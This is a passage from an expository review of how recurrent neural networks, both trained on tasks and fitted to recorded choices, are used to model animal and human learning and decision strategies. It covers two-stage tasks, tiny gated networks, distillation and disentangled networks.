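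The agent also differed from animals doing the same task. When a rare transition leads to a reward, a Bayesian learner moves towards the option that usually leads to the rewarded state. Networks fitted to the choices of several rats and mice instead moved towards indifference between the options. The rats and the trained agent therefore show the same pattern of stay probabilities but follow different rules to produce it.

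None of this refutes the wider proposal that slow training by reward can create a faster learning algorithm in the activity of the prefrontal cortex. The agent clearly learned such an algorithm, but the two-stage result no longer supports the claim that the algorithm plans. Wang and colleagues also made predictions that don't depend on calling the algorithm model-based. For example, they predicted that disrupting dopamine signals during an animal's initial training should prevent the model-based pattern from developing. Testing predictions like this would test the theory more directly than finding another match in stay probabilities.

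Misleading signatures appear in memory tasks as well as in reward learning. *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks* (Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski, 2023) used a task in which a subject sees a series of pictures and reports whether the last one matches the first. Monkeys and people are often similarly accurate but make different errors. Whether a monkey mistakenly answers "yes" depends on where the last picture appeared earlier in the series, while people's mistakes hardly depend on position. Earlier researchers had interpreted the monkeys' pattern as a strategy based on recency.

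Tsuda and colleagues trained networks of 5 to 500 gated units for up to 50,000 trials. With training, the networks' errors went from random to monkey-like to human-like, although the reward scheme did not favour recency. The researchers analysed a 25-unit network and traced its monkey-like phase to the way training gradually organised its hidden states. They found no recency strategy behind it. Monkeys and people might therefore be at different points in one course of learning. The monkey-like phase did not show clearly in some versions of the task, at least partly because the researchers had sampled too few trials or stages of training. A researcher could also match a network to either species by choosing when to stop training.

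### Training under human limits

If a brain's limits help determine its strategy, a network without those limits may solve the task differently. Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* by measuring limits in people and then imposing them on networks.

In one task, a ball enters an H-shaped maze and becomes invisible. It turns left or right, then up or down, and leaves by one of four exits. Three clicks mark its entry, its second turn and its exit. The ball moves at a constant speed and the arms can differ in length, so the first interval between clicks is evidence about which side the ball took, and the second about which exit it used.

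Suppose the first interval has a likelihood of 0.6 if the ball went left and 0.4 if it went right. The second interval has likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.03 for the two left exits, and 0.7 and 0.1 for the two right exits. The optimal strategy multiplies the likelihoods along each path and picks the first right exit, at 0.28, over the best left path, at 0.036. A hierarchical strategy commits to the left after the first interval, then picks the better of the two left exits. A counterfactual strategy also starts on the left, but goes back and considers the right when neither left exit fits. A postdictive strategy waits for the second interval before choosing a side, but adds the likelihoods of the two exits on that side.

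The counterfactual model predicted the choices of 47 participants best, even on choices held out from fitting. The eye movements of four other people were also consistent with the model. These people often looked towards one side early in the trial, and switched sides more often after a wrong first look than after a right one.

Further experiments measured what might prevent people from using the optimal strategy. When participants had to track four invisible balls at once, they did worse than their own timing precision would allow, which suggests a limit on parallel processing. When they saw the maze only after the clicks and had to rely on memory, their judgements became noisier. In another version, participants could reveal a hidden half of the maze and reconsider. When the correct exit was in the hidden half, people with noisier memories revealed it less often. This relationship explained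 only about 18% of the variation between people, so it is weak evidence that people adjust their strategy to their own limits.

Ramadan and colleagues trained six versions of a 128-unit network, each from 50 random starts. All received the arm lengths and two intervals with human-like timing noise. The networks without further limits behaved like the optimal model. Networks used the hierarchical strategy when the researchers added a bottleneck that made them choose a side and then directed their attention mainly to the arms on that side.

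The basic networks were trained to pick the true exit, which a person with noisy measurements can't always work out. The next networks kept the bottleneck but were trained to pick the exit most consistent with their own measurements. They began to switch attention between sides and behaved almost optimally again. The networks behaved like the counterfactual model, and so most like people, only when each switch also added noise to the remembered intervals. As the noise in these networks increased, their strategy changed gradually from optimal to counterfactual and then to hierarchical.

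The bottleneck nearly built in the hierarchical strategy, so that part of the result is unsurprising. The return to near-optimal behaviour, and the appearance of counterfactual revisions at intermediate noise, are more informative because the researchers did not impose them directly. Separate experiments had also suggested the limits, so the researchers are less likely to have chosen them just to get a match. But the comparison with people relied on four named strategies, and Ramadan and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of strategies might describe people better.

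### Training on the errors themselves

Another approach is to make human or animal errors the training target. Radmard did this for a visual memory task in which the subject sees two coloured items, waits, and reports the colour of the one indicated by a cue. People and monkeys sometimes report the colour of the other item (a swap error). Their responses therefore form two clusters, while those of a network trained to minimise squared error form one, around the correct colour.

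To reproduce both clusters, Radmard borrowed a method from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. After the cue, the network's output starts noisy and gradually settles on a colour. Training adjusts the weights so that the final colours match the desired distribution, including swaps. Radmard also tried to induce swaps in a network trained for correct answers, by moving the items closer together than in training or adding noise to its activity, but neither change produced a second cluster.

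The comparison with the brain used prefrontal recordings from two macaques over about 8,700 trials, with a swap rate of roughly 10%. In the space of neural activity, the average responses to different colours formed a ring in one plane for the upper item and in another for the lower. The planes were roughly perpendicular before the cue, then quickly became almost parallel and stayed that way until the response.

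Networks trained only for correct answers did not fully reproduce this alignment. Networks trained by the new method without any swaps in the target also lacked the rapid change, but networks trained to swap on 5–10% of trials reproduced it. This shows that the errors made a difference, not just the training method. The recordings came from trials on which the monkeys answered accurately, so learning to make errors affected how the networks represented colours even on trials without errors.

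The evidence has limits beyond the small number of animals. Radmard set the pattern of swap errors by hand to resemble published findings instead of fitting it to one set of participants. Because the training target contains these errors, Radmard's networks can suggest how a brain produces them but not why it has not learned to avoid them. The networks of Ramadan and colleagues do offer a reason for their errors, since limits on attention and memory cause them to revise decisions imperfectly.

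### Where task training works better

Training for reward can produce animal-like behaviour when an efficient strategy is also the one animals use. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The agents saw only small video frames and chose when to respond. They earned 1 point for a correct response during the motion and lost 0.1 points for responding outside that period.

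The agents were faster and more accurate when the motion was stronger, as primates are. They also combined evidence over time, since their accuracy exceeded 80.3%, the most a model using a single time step could reach. In about 73% of units in the recurrent layer, activity built up at a rate related to motion strength, as it does in neurons in a parietal area of the monkey brain. Agents that placed more weight on future rewards responded more slowly and more accurately. This resembles the trade-off between speed and accuracy in primates, but the researchers had to train separate agents for each balance, while a person can change it when told to hurry.

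Decoding the recurrent layer's activity also revealed changes of mind, in which the predicted choice flipped before the agent responded. These were more common on difficult trials and corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them, as in monkeys. Wispinski and colleagues then trained ten agents to respond by moving a simulated arm, and compared them with 13 people. Both groups sometimes changed direction mid-movement, usually to correct an error. This tendency was clear in people but only just statistically significant in the agents (P = 0.048).

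Two control experiments help explain the resemblance. Agents without recurrent connections appeared to wait for one extreme sample of motion instead of accumulating evidence. Agents trained only on noiseless motion were generally no more accurate than a single time step allows. Memory and noise therefore seem necessary for the primate-like strategy, which supports the argument that tasks and constraints determine which mechanisms agents learn. But accumulating evidence is close to optimal for many such tasks, so these results do not show that training for reward will produce an animal's strategy where the animal is far from optimal. The agents also lacked neural and motor delays, and responded faster and less variably than primates do.

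The form of a network's input may matter as much as the task. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 43 visual memory tasks, such as judging whether two objects belong to the same category. Some networks received images processed by a pretrained vision model. Others, like most task-trained networks, received lists of numbers giving each object's identity, category and position. For 12 of the tasks, the researchers also tested 20 people per task and measured human consistency, the trial-by-trial correlation between a network's accuracy and people's.

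Networks given symbols could reach an accuracy of 93–99%, compared with 70–81% for those given images. To compare them at similar accuracy, the researchers used versions of the symbol networks saved when their accuracy was about 80%. The networks given images were still more consistent with human responses, by 0.199 on average, and this advantage held across all five network designs and all 18 conditions. The best networks reached only 64% of the consistency between groups of people. Large pretrained vision-language models, one of which was more accurate than the participants, matched the pattern of human responses less closely than most of the networks trained on images did.

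Bai and colleagues then exchanged parts of the networks. A network trained on symbols had a human consistency of 0.082 after full training. When the researchers froze its recurrent weights, gave it images and retrained only its input and output layers, its consistency rose to 0.446, almost the same as the 0.452 of a network trained on images from the start. Its internal dynamics also became as similar to those of image-trained networks as those networks' dynamics were to one another. The reverse exchange raised consistency only to 0.138, probably because the symbols make every object equally different from every other and so can't reflect which particular images people confuse.

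This result partly supports the use of networks trained on symbols, since their recurrent weights can support human-like responses when given richer input. It also shows that a behavioural score may reveal little about the recurrent computation, because networks with the same recurrent weights had consistencies of 0.082 and 0.446. The vision model's pretraining may explain part of the advantage. The networks barely learned the tasks with a random, untrained vision model, so the researchers could not separate the effect of images from the effect of pretraining on them.

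## Fitting networks of one to four units to individual choices

A network trained for reward may learn a strategy that no animal uses. Ji-An and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting each network to the recorded choices of a single animal or person. They also keep the networks tiny, often with one to four units, so that an analyst can see the whole strategy. Mattar describes the aim in UC San Diego's announcement, *How Do We Reach Decisions?*, as discovering "how individual brains actually learn to make decisions", whether or not the decisions are good. The announcement contrasts this approach with older models, which it describes as assuming optimal choices. Bayesian observer models do assume this, but Q-learning and its variants do not.

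### Few latent variables, many parameters

With one unit, the hidden state is a single number, and in a two-option task each value corresponds to one value of the logit. The four curves of a bandit's phase portrait therefore fully describe the network's behavior. Plotting a two-unit network takes a plane for each input, with arrows showing where each state goes next. A two-dimensional plot can't show the full dynamics of a network with more than two units.

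A network with few latent variables can still have many parameters. The cognitive models in the study had 2 to 10 parameters, while the networks with one or two units had 40 to 80. Basic Q-learning has two latent variables, Q(A) and Q(B), and two parameters. The one-unit network has a single latent variable, which it updates like this:

r = σ(a₁h + b₁)

z = σ(a₂h + b₂)

n = tanh(b₃ + r(a₃h + b₄))

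h ← (1 − z)n + zh

Here σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The gate z and the candidate n work as in any gated unit, and a second gate, r, sets how much of the old state enters n. In the one-unit networks, each input selects its own set of weights and offsets. The software stores nine numbers per set, two of which are redundant because they are added to others. That makes 36 numbers for the bandit's four inputs and 72 for the two-stage task's eight, not counting the readout.

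Without adding latent variables, the extra parameters let the network fit a separate curve for each input, whereas a Q-learner with forgetting has to use straight lines with the same slope. In networks of two or more units, ordinary gated units with one shared set of weights did about as well.

Ji-An and colleagues chose gated units partly because the units' activity is the network's entire state. Another popular design, the long short-term memory network, stores a second list of numbers alongside its output, so counting its units would understate the number of latent variables.

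### Fitting and scoring one subject

The network predicts the next choice from the last choice, the second-stage state it led to (if the task has one) and the reward. Training maximises the likelihood of the subject's choices, with a penalty on the absolute size of the recurrent weights. It stops when predictions on a separate validation set have not improved for 200 rounds.

Choosing the strength of the penalty using the test data would make the network seem to predict better than it does. Nested cross-validation prevents this with a second loop inside the rotation through ten parts. While one part serves as the test set, each of the other nine takes a turn as the validation set, which produces nine candidate networks. The researchers keep the one with the best average performance on its training and validation data, and only then score it on the test set.

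Cognitive models went through the same loops, although their only setting was the random starting point for the fit.

The networks have more parameters than the cognitive models, so they need more data. They needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the cognitive models, and did worse than them with fewer. To check for overfitting in larger samples, the researchers simulated choices from known Q-learning-type and Bayesian agents. The best network matched the predictions of the model that generated the choices and had the same number of latent variables.

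### Eight datasets and the dimensionality of behaviour

The data came from earlier studies of six tasks. The last column of the table gives the range of network sizes that best predicted choices.

| Task | Subjects | Trials | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 15,500 in total | 1–2 |
| Reversal learning | 10 mice | 67,009 in total | 1–2 |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 33,957 in total | 1–2 |
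| Two-stage | 10 mice | 133,974 in total | 1–2 |
| Two-stage with changing transitions | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 1–4 |
| Reversal learning with three options | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5–20 |
| Drifting bandit with four options | 918 people | 150 each | 5–20 |
| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5–20 |

The comparison included more than 30 cognitive models for the animal tasks and more than ten for the human ones. These models included model-free, model-based and Bayesian learners, with additions such as forgetting and a tendency to repeat choices. In every animal dataset, a network predicted choices best. Each network also predicted choices better than every cognitive model with the same number of latent variables, including Bayesian observers that knew how the task worked, so the animals were not making the best use of what they had seen.

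Some of the gains were small. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on how consistent the gains were across species and tasks. Comparing models with the same number of latent variables also favours the networks, which have far more parameters. The result shows that the hand-written updates miss something about how the animals use a few stored quantities, but not that the networks are simpler.

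The dimensionality of behaviour is the smallest number of functions of the past that predicts future choices as well as possible. Ji-An and colleagues estimate it by adding units until the predictions stop improving. They choose the largest network that predicts significantly better than every smaller one.

The estimate may be too low if the data are limited or if one of the subject's latent variables changes very slowly, and too high if gated units need several dimensions to represent one strongly nonlinear variable. The ten test scores are also not independent, because they come from networks with overlapping training data, so the significance tests may be less reliable than they look.

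A low-dimensional system can still be complex, because one number could in principle store an entire history. With the update h ← 0.1h + 0.1r, where r is now the reward and h starts at 0, the outcomes 1, 0, 1 leave h at 0.101, and each digit after the decimal point records one trial. A small gated network has no practical way to read out those digits separately. The number of latent variables is therefore informative only because the updates and readout are fairly simple.

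A test by another group also suggests that two units are too few to model people's choices. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 1,392 people playing short games with two slot machines. After four instructed plays, each person made either one or six free choices, and the models predicted the first free choice. Compared with always predicting the overall choice frequencies, a logistic model improved the log-likelihood by 21.7%, a two-unit gated network by 31.2% and a larger gated network by 37.2%. The two-unit network achieved about three-fifths of the larger network's gain over the logistic model. However, each network was fitted to all participants together, with the participant's identity as an input, so the study did not test two-unit networks fitted to each person separately.

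### Learning rates that depend on preference

The one-unit network for one monkey had a mostly model-free phase portrait. Unrewarded choices moved its preference towards indifference, and a failure on one side did not have the same effect as a reward on the other. Unexpected rewards changed its preference a lot. But the curves in the portrait were not straight, so no single learning rate could describe them.

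To measure this, Ji-An and colleagues define an effective learning rate at each logit L, relative to the fixed point L* of the current input:

α(L) = ΔL / (L* − L)

The effective learning rate is the fraction of the remaining distance to the fixed point that the learner covers in one trial. For the reward trace, it is 0.3 everywhere. For the Bayesian learner in the earlier comparison, a rewarded left choice has a fixed point at about 3.3, and the effective learning rate is about 0.16 at a logit of −3 and 0.41 at a logit of 2. A state-dependent learning rate is therefore not unique to the monkey's network, which is unusual because it combines curved lines with model-free fixed points.

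The portrait had two other unexpected features. After unrewarded choices, the curves for the two sides coincided near indifference but separated at extreme logits, which suggests that the monkey's tendency to repeat a choice depended on the strength of its existing preference. The fixed points for rewarded choices were also unequal, which Ji-An and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity to rewards from one option than from the other.

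They tested these features with targeted model comparisons and with a classifier. For the classifier, they trained another recurrent network to distinguish choices simulated by the fitted networks from choices simulated by ordinary model-free learners, then applied it to the animals' real choices. It can show which of the two kinds of model an animal resembles more, but the animal may follow neither. Some features appeared in several animals, while others were specific to one.

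### Setpoints and indifference after a reward

The two-stage task has eight inputs, so a phase portrait with one curve per input is crowded. A preference setpoint reduces each curve to one number, the logit that the learner would reach if that input were repeated forever, divided by the largest such logit for any input. For example, the reward trace's fixed points of 3, −3 and 0 become setpoints of 1, −1 and 0.

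In the two-stage task, several rats and mice differed from the trained two-stage agent by moving towards indifference, and the setpoints of the networks fitted to these animals show this. The setpoints were near zero when A1 led to S2 by a rare transition and then to a reward. The effect was similar but weaker in the version with changing transitions.

The strength of this reward-induced indifference had a correlation of 0.62 with task performance across animals (P = 0.008), so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of fitting. But the correlation can't show whether indifference helps an animal earn more or whether successful animals share some other trait that produces it.

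Ji-An and colleagues report that none of their cognitive models had this pattern, but a familiar mechanism, a mixture of model-free and model-based learning, could produce it. If values range from −1 to 1, then after many rewards of this kind the model-free part values A1 at 1. The model-based part values S2 at 1 and S1 at −1, so it values A1 at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. If the model-based part has a weight of 0.625, the two contributions cancel exactly. The researchers fit a mixture like this to the two-stage data, but the networks predicted choices better. The animals' full strategy is therefore probably more than such a mixture, even if the indifference comes from one.

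Doubt about the transitions could also cause indifference. An animal that is 80% sure that A1 usually leads to S1 would be only 50% sure after one rare transition, and a reward in S2 would then favour neither option. If this were the cause, the effect should be strongest in the version with changing transitions, but it was weaker there.

### Unrewarded values that drift towards the other option

For two-unit networks, Ji-An and colleagues used a readout in which each unit sets the score of only one option. Each unit then serves as an action value, so the arrows in the plane can be compared directly with those of Q-learning. In basic Q-learning, every arrow is parallel to an axis because only the chosen option's value changes.

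In one monkey's network, the arrows tilted slightly after a reward, meaning that the unchosen option lost some value. After an unrewarded choice, the arrows led to the diagonal, where the two options have equal values, so the chosen option's value drifted towards the other's instead of towards zero.

The researchers turned this pattern into a cognitive model. After a reward, the updates are:

Q(chosen) ← D·Q(chosen) + 1

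Q(unchosen) ← Q(unchosen) − b

After no reward, only the chosen option changes:

Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α₀(Q(unchosen) − Q(chosen))

D sets how much of the old value remains after a reward, b is a small loss, and α₀ is the rate of drift. A separate program that searches for short equations also recovered the drift rule from the two-unit network.

Suppose the monkey tries an option worth 0.3 when the other is worth 0.5, and gets no reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary Q-learning lowers the option's value to 0.27. With α₀ = 0.1, the drift rule raises it to 0.32, so a failure makes the monkey slightly more willing to choose the worse option again. If the monkey's favourite option keeps failing, ordinary Q-learning predicts that the monkey will eventually prefer the other one, whereas the drift rule predicts only that it will become indifferent between them.

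To check the rule, the researchers compared this model with model-free learners whose values drift towards zero. It predicted choices better than they did and almost as well as the two-unit network, although it has only four parameters, including the inverse temperature. The result is useful even to someone who distrusts neural networks, because the final model can be judged without one. Data from new animals would be a stronger test, since the rule came from a network fitted to one monkey.

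The drift rule is hard to distinguish from ordinary forgetting. On unrewarded trials, it multiplies the difference between the two values by 1 − α₀, whichever side the monkey chose, and so does Katahira's forgetting Q-learner. The two models differ at the next reward. If D = 0.7 and a run of failures has left both values at 2, a reward adds 0.4 to the chosen one. If forgetting had reduced both values to zero, the reward would add 1. A monkey that follows the drift rule therefore keeps a record of how good the options have been overall, even when it has no preference between them, and the second latent variable represents this record.

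### Dynamical regression

With more than two latent variables, Ji-An and colleagues summarise the network by regression. For each input, they fit the change in each option's score as a weighted sum of the current scores. With two options:

ΔP(A) ≈ k₀ + k₁P(A) + k₂P(B)

P is the score that enters the softmax. After an unrewarded choice of A, Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 gives k₀ = 0, k₁ = −0.1 and k₂ = 0. The drift rule with the same rate gives k₂ = 0.1 instead, and the monkey's network also had a positive k₂.

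Applied to people, the method suggested several effects that the standard models lacked:

- In reversal learning with three options, an outcome changed the preferences for all three, but differently for the chosen and unchosen ones.
- In the four-option bandit, a reward sometimes lowered the value of options the person had not chosen.
- In the original two-stage task, the value of a rewarded first choice drifted towards a level that depended on whether the transition was common or rare.

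Adding these effects to the cognitive models improved their predictions. For example, one revised model of the four-option bandit compares each reward with a reference point, so a payout of 40 points lowers the value of the chosen option if the person's reference point is 50. The model uses a separate reference point for unchosen options.

Regression replaces each curve with a straight line, or each curved surface with a flat one, so it averages away effects such as state-dependent learning rates. In the human results, the analysed networks had three or four latent variables, while those that predicted people best had 5 to 20. The reported effects therefore describe networks that missed some of the predictable behaviour. A regression on a 20-unit network with 20 separate scores would give 420 coefficients for every input, which would be about as hard to read as the weights.

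### Students trained on a teacher's predictions

A person who completes 150 to 200 trials provides too little data to train even a tiny network directly. Ji-An and colleagues therefore use knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher has 20 units and trains on the choices of many subjects. It also receives each subject's identity, which it converts into a short list of numbers describing that subject. The student then trains on one subject's trials to match the teacher's choice probabilities instead of the subject's actual choices.

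A probability is a more informative target than a choice. If the teacher gives option A a probability of 0.73, the student's loss on that trial is lowest when it also outputs 0.73, whereas the recorded choice would only push the student towards 0 or 1. A researcher would need roughly 80 trials with the same history to estimate that probability to within about 0.05 from choices alone.

The researchers measured the benefit of a teacher in one representative mouse from the task with changing transitions. A tiny network needed about 3,000 of the mouse's trials to beat the best model-free learner with the same number of latent variables, but only 350 when it had a teacher. The teacher also learned from roughly 200,000 trials by the other 16 mice, so the total amount of data was not smaller.

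A student is therefore a compressed version of the teacher's account of a subject. If the subject has contributed only a few hundred trials, much of that account must come from other subjects who seem similar, so a curve in the student's phase portrait might be typical of the group rather than of the individual mouse. Errors can also pass from teacher to student. Ji-An and colleagues point out that a teacher's side biases can survive in the student even when the student's training data include mirror-image copies of every trial. This helps if the mouse has the bias, but a bias the teacher learned by mistake could survive in the same way.

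The researchers report that the student predicts the subject's real choices well. This limits how wrong the student can be overall, but it doesn't show that any particular feature belongs to the individual. A more direct check would be to fit one network with a teacher and one without to animals with thousands of trials, and see whether the same features appear in both.

The same caution applies to the dimensionality of human behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that models of people may need 5 to 20 latent variables because the human tasks have more options and human thinking is richer. But each student network was trained to imitate a 20-unit teacher, so the estimate also depends on how many units are needed to reproduce that teacher.

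The human scores also come from an unusual data split. Each person completed a single block, so the researchers picked about an eighth of the trials at random for testing and trained on most of the others. During training, the network received the test choices as inputs to later trials but never had to predict them. The researchers used simulated choices to confirm that this did not leak the answers. But the scores measure how well a network fills in gaps within a session, which may be easier than predicting the person's choices in the next session.

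### What small gated networks cannot express

A tiny network can fail to capture a strategy because its units can't produce the necessary dynamics. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, proved that one gated unit without input has at most three fixed points, at most two of them stable. A constant input only shifts the offsets, so the same limit applies to each curve in a one-unit phase portrait. The limit also holds for networks that update once per trial, because the gate z changes how fast the state moves but not where the fixed points are.

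A person's weak preferences might fade after a failure while strong preferences, for either side, survive it. To model this, a network would need three stable points on unrewarded trials, one at indifference and one on each side. A single gated unit cannot have all three, however much data it is fitted to. The best one-unit fit would probably misrepresent either the weak or the strong preferences.

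Two units allow far more kinds of dynamics than one. Jordan and colleagues found examples with up to five stable points, as well as limit cycles. But they found no exact line attractor, only short stretches along which the state moves very slowly. Two-unit networks also failed to learn a ring of fixed points, though networks approximated one better as the researchers increased the number of units to 16. These results come from a search and from training experiments, so they don't prove that two units can't produce an exact line attractor or a ring of fixed points.

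The limitation affects the drift rule, which on unrewarded trials needs a line of fixed points where the two values are equal. A two-unit gated network can probably only approximate that line, so its record of how good the options have been would slowly decay. An analyst could mistake this decay for the monkey's own forgetting. Ji-An and colleagues accept that more complex behaviour may need a different architecture, such as the disentangled networks of Miller and colleagues.

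## Networks that pay a cost for the information they use

Keeping a network to one or two units limits how many latent variables it has, but not how they interact. In a two-unit gated network, each unit's update can still depend on the last choice, the last reward and the state of both units. Miller and colleagues limit these interactions with a disentangled recurrent network. It has room for five latent variables, but its training loss includes a penalty for the information that each variable carries or receives. A variable remains in use after training only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. Researchers usually call the network DisRNN, but *A Disentangled Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Neural Connectivity and Dynamics* (2025) uses the same abbreviation for a different network.

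### A separate update for each variable

The disentangled network has a separate small network for each latent variable. On every trial, this update network produces a target u and a weight w between 0 and 1, and the variable moves part of the way towards the target:

z ← (1 − w)z̃ + wu

The update has the same form as in a gated unit or in Q-learning, with w as the learning rate. Another small network turns the latent variables into choice probabilities.

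The tilde marks a noisy copy. Each latent variable passes through a noisy channel between trials. Each of the five update networks receives the last choice, the last reward and all five latent variables, with a separate noisy channel for each input. This gives 35 input channels, in addition to the five state channels that carry the latent variables between trials. Given an input z, a channel draws its output from a normal distribution with mean mz and variance s. Training sets m and s separately for each channel. A channel is open when m is near 1 and s is near 0, which makes its output almost an exact copy of z, and closed when m = 0 and s = 1, which makes its output pure noise.

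An analyst can therefore start by using a list of 40 noise levels to see which variables the network uses and what each update depends on. The analyst can then plot how each open variable changes after each kind of trial.

### What a channel costs

The cost of a channel is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the channel's output with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1:

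cost = ½(m²z² + s − 1 − ln s)

The penalty for a closed channel is ½(0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0. With m = z = 1 and noise variance s = 0.01, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 2.3 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Each further tenfold cut in the noise variance adds about 1.15 nats.

The term m²z² discourages the network from overcoming the noise by making the signal larger. With s = 1, a signal of z = 10 would stand out from the noise as clearly as z = 1 does when s = 0.01, but the penalty would be 50 nats.

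The total loss is

prediction error + λ × (sum of the channel costs)

where λ is the information penalty, which the original paper calls β. With λ = 0.003, opening a channel that costs 2.3 nats is worthwhile only if it cuts the prediction error by at least 0.007 nats per trial. With λ = 0.03, the improvement has to be 0.07, about a tenth of the error of a model that always guesses 0.5.

The information penalty also removes much of the freedom to choose coordinates. In the original layout of the two-trace learner, the reward trace depends on the last choice and reward, and the choice trace depends only on the last choice. With the two state channels, that makes five open channels. In the rotated layout, each unit's update depends on the choice, the reward and the other unit, which makes eight open channels with the state channels included. If each open channel adds 2.3 nats, the penalty is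 11.5 nats for the original layout and 18.4 for the rotated one. The disentangled network's loss is therefore lower for the original layout, which is easier to read, whereas an ordinary network's loss is the same for both.

The penalty weighs more heavily on strategies that rely on slow memories, though, because noise enters the state on every trial and builds up in variables that change slowly. With s = 0.01, a variable that keeps 70% of its value per trial accumulates a noise variance of about 0.01, while one that keeps 99% accumulates about 0.49. To keep the slow variable's noise as low as the fast one's, its state channel would need a noise variance of about 0.0002, which carries a penalty of about 4.3 nats. Slow memories therefore have to improve predictions more than fast ones before training will keep them.

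### Recovering the rules of simulated agents

Miller and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents whose rules they knew. Each agent played 1,000 sessions of 500 trials on a two-armed bandit whose reward probabilities drifted independently.

For a Q-learning agent with α = 0.3 and β = 3, the network kept two latent variables open. It updated each one using the last choice and reward, and neither variable affected the other. Their values closely followed Q(left) and Q(right), although they centred on 0 instead of 0.5. Each changed only when the agent chose the matching option. The other three variables stayed near zero.

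The leaky actor-critic agent was a harder test because its reward average V affects how it updates its preference between the options. The network again used two variables. One received only the reward and closely followed V. The other received the choice, the reward and the first variable, and followed the agent's preference for left over right. The network therefore recovered both the agent's variables and the direction of the influence between them.

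Gated networks fitted to the same data were less reliable. Two-unit networks often separated the two action values of the Q-learner, but on the actor-critic data each unit's update depended on both inputs and on the other unit. Fitting ten-unit networks and keeping the two directions with the most variance didn't help, because those directions were entangled too. The gated networks were standard ones, without the changes Ji-An and colleagues made to theirs, so the comparison doesn't fully test the tiny-network method.

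Whether the networks recovered the right structure also depended on λ. The researchers tried nine values between 0.00001 and 0.1, with three networks at each, on the two bandit agents and on a third agent that kept a running total of evidence up to a bound. When λ was too high, the networks had fewer open channels than the agent's rules required and predicted worse. When λ was too low, they predicted well but opened unnecessary channels. The right structure appeared at the highest values of λ that still gave good predictions, and every network with the right number of open channels also had the right structure.

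A practical rule is therefore to raise λ until the predictions begin to get worse, then use the last value before that. This worked on agents with simple, fixed rules, with half a million choices from each bandit agent. An animal's rules may be more complex or change over time, and it may not provide as many choices.

The number of open channels depends on the noise threshold chosen. In the 2023 tests, a channel counted as open if its noise was below 0.3, while a later study used 0.5. At a noise variance of 0.5, a channel can still pass about half a bit per trial, so a missing arrow in a diagram of the network may mean a weak influence rather than none.

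### Fits to twenty rats

Miller and colleagues then fitted the network to 20 rats that had played the drifting bandit. The benchmark was demanding because researchers had already studied the same rats intensively and built a cognitive model of their behavior by hand. That model adds up three influences on choice. The first favors recently rewarded choices and changes quickly, the second favors repeating past choices and changes more slowly, and the third changes very slowly and resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck is due to end.

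The researchers fitted each model to a rat's odd-numbered sessions and tested it on the even-numbered ones, then did the reverse. They scored it by normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the rat's actual choices. With a penalty of λ = 0.003, the disentangled networks predicted the rats' choices about as well as the hand-built model. With λ = 0.001, the weakest penalty tested on these rats, they did slightly better than the hand-built model and about as well as a long short-term memory network whose size and training time the researchers had tuned.

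A much less constrained network predicted these data only slightly better than the hand-built model, so there was probably not much left for any model to predict. The advantage of the disentangled network is that it reached this level without a researcher proposing the equations and can suggest a different structure for the same behaviour.

For the same rats, one-unit gated networks scored 2.16 percentage points lower in normalised likelihood than two-unit ones. Three-unit networks scored 0.34 points higher than two-unit networks, and the best of the larger sizes scored about half a point higher. Two latent variables therefore seem to be slightly too few for these rats, whereas one or two were enough for most of the animals that Ji-An and colleagues studied. Those animals did different tasks, so the results don't conflict.

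### One rat, three models

For one rat, the researchers show the networks fitted at three strengths of the penalty. As λ falls, the number of latent variables rises from one to three:

| λ | Latent variables | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | A single variable both seeks rewards and repeats choices |
| 0.01 | 2 | A slower variable depends only on the rat's own choices |
| 0.003 | 3 | A much slower variable depends on rewards and on the choice-tracking variable, and affects how both other variables update |

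It is hard to say which of these is the rat's strategy, and the rule that worked for simulated agents doesn't settle it. Those agents had a fixed number of variables, and once a network had found them, extra channels barely improved its predictions. Across the 20 rats, though, predictions still improved slightly when λ fell from 0.003 to 0.001, so the rule would favour a network at least as complex as the third one. More data might favour a still more complex one.

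The simplest network combines reward-seeking and repetition in its single variable, which could easily mislead an analyst into thinking that one process produces both. The second network separates out a slow tendency to repeat choices, although its fast variable still shows some repetition. The one-variable model is better read as a compressed description of at least two processes than as evidence that the rat has only one.

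The third variable is the most interesting and the least certain. The hand-built model also has a very slow component, so both methods give evidence that something in this behaviour changes slowly. But that component only adds to the choice, whereas the network's third variable changes how the other variables learn. Miller and colleagues note that hand-built models of related tasks sometimes include this kind of influence, but they could not tell whether any of them matches the one in the network. The evidence for it comes from a network fitted to one rat, and would be more convincing if the same influence appeared in networks trained from other random weights, and in other rats.

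The researcher also chooses the value of λ rather than measuring it from the rat. The data don't show that a brain faces this penalty for using information, or a larger one for slow memories. The slow variables may appear late partly because the noisy channels penalize them more. The researchers recommend fitting several networks at each of several penalties and inspecting them all, and they treat the result as a hypothesis that still needs testing. On that reading, the three networks describe one rat at different levels of detail, and the features that deserve the most trust are those that persist as λ falls, which here are a fast response to reward and a slower tendency to repeat choices.

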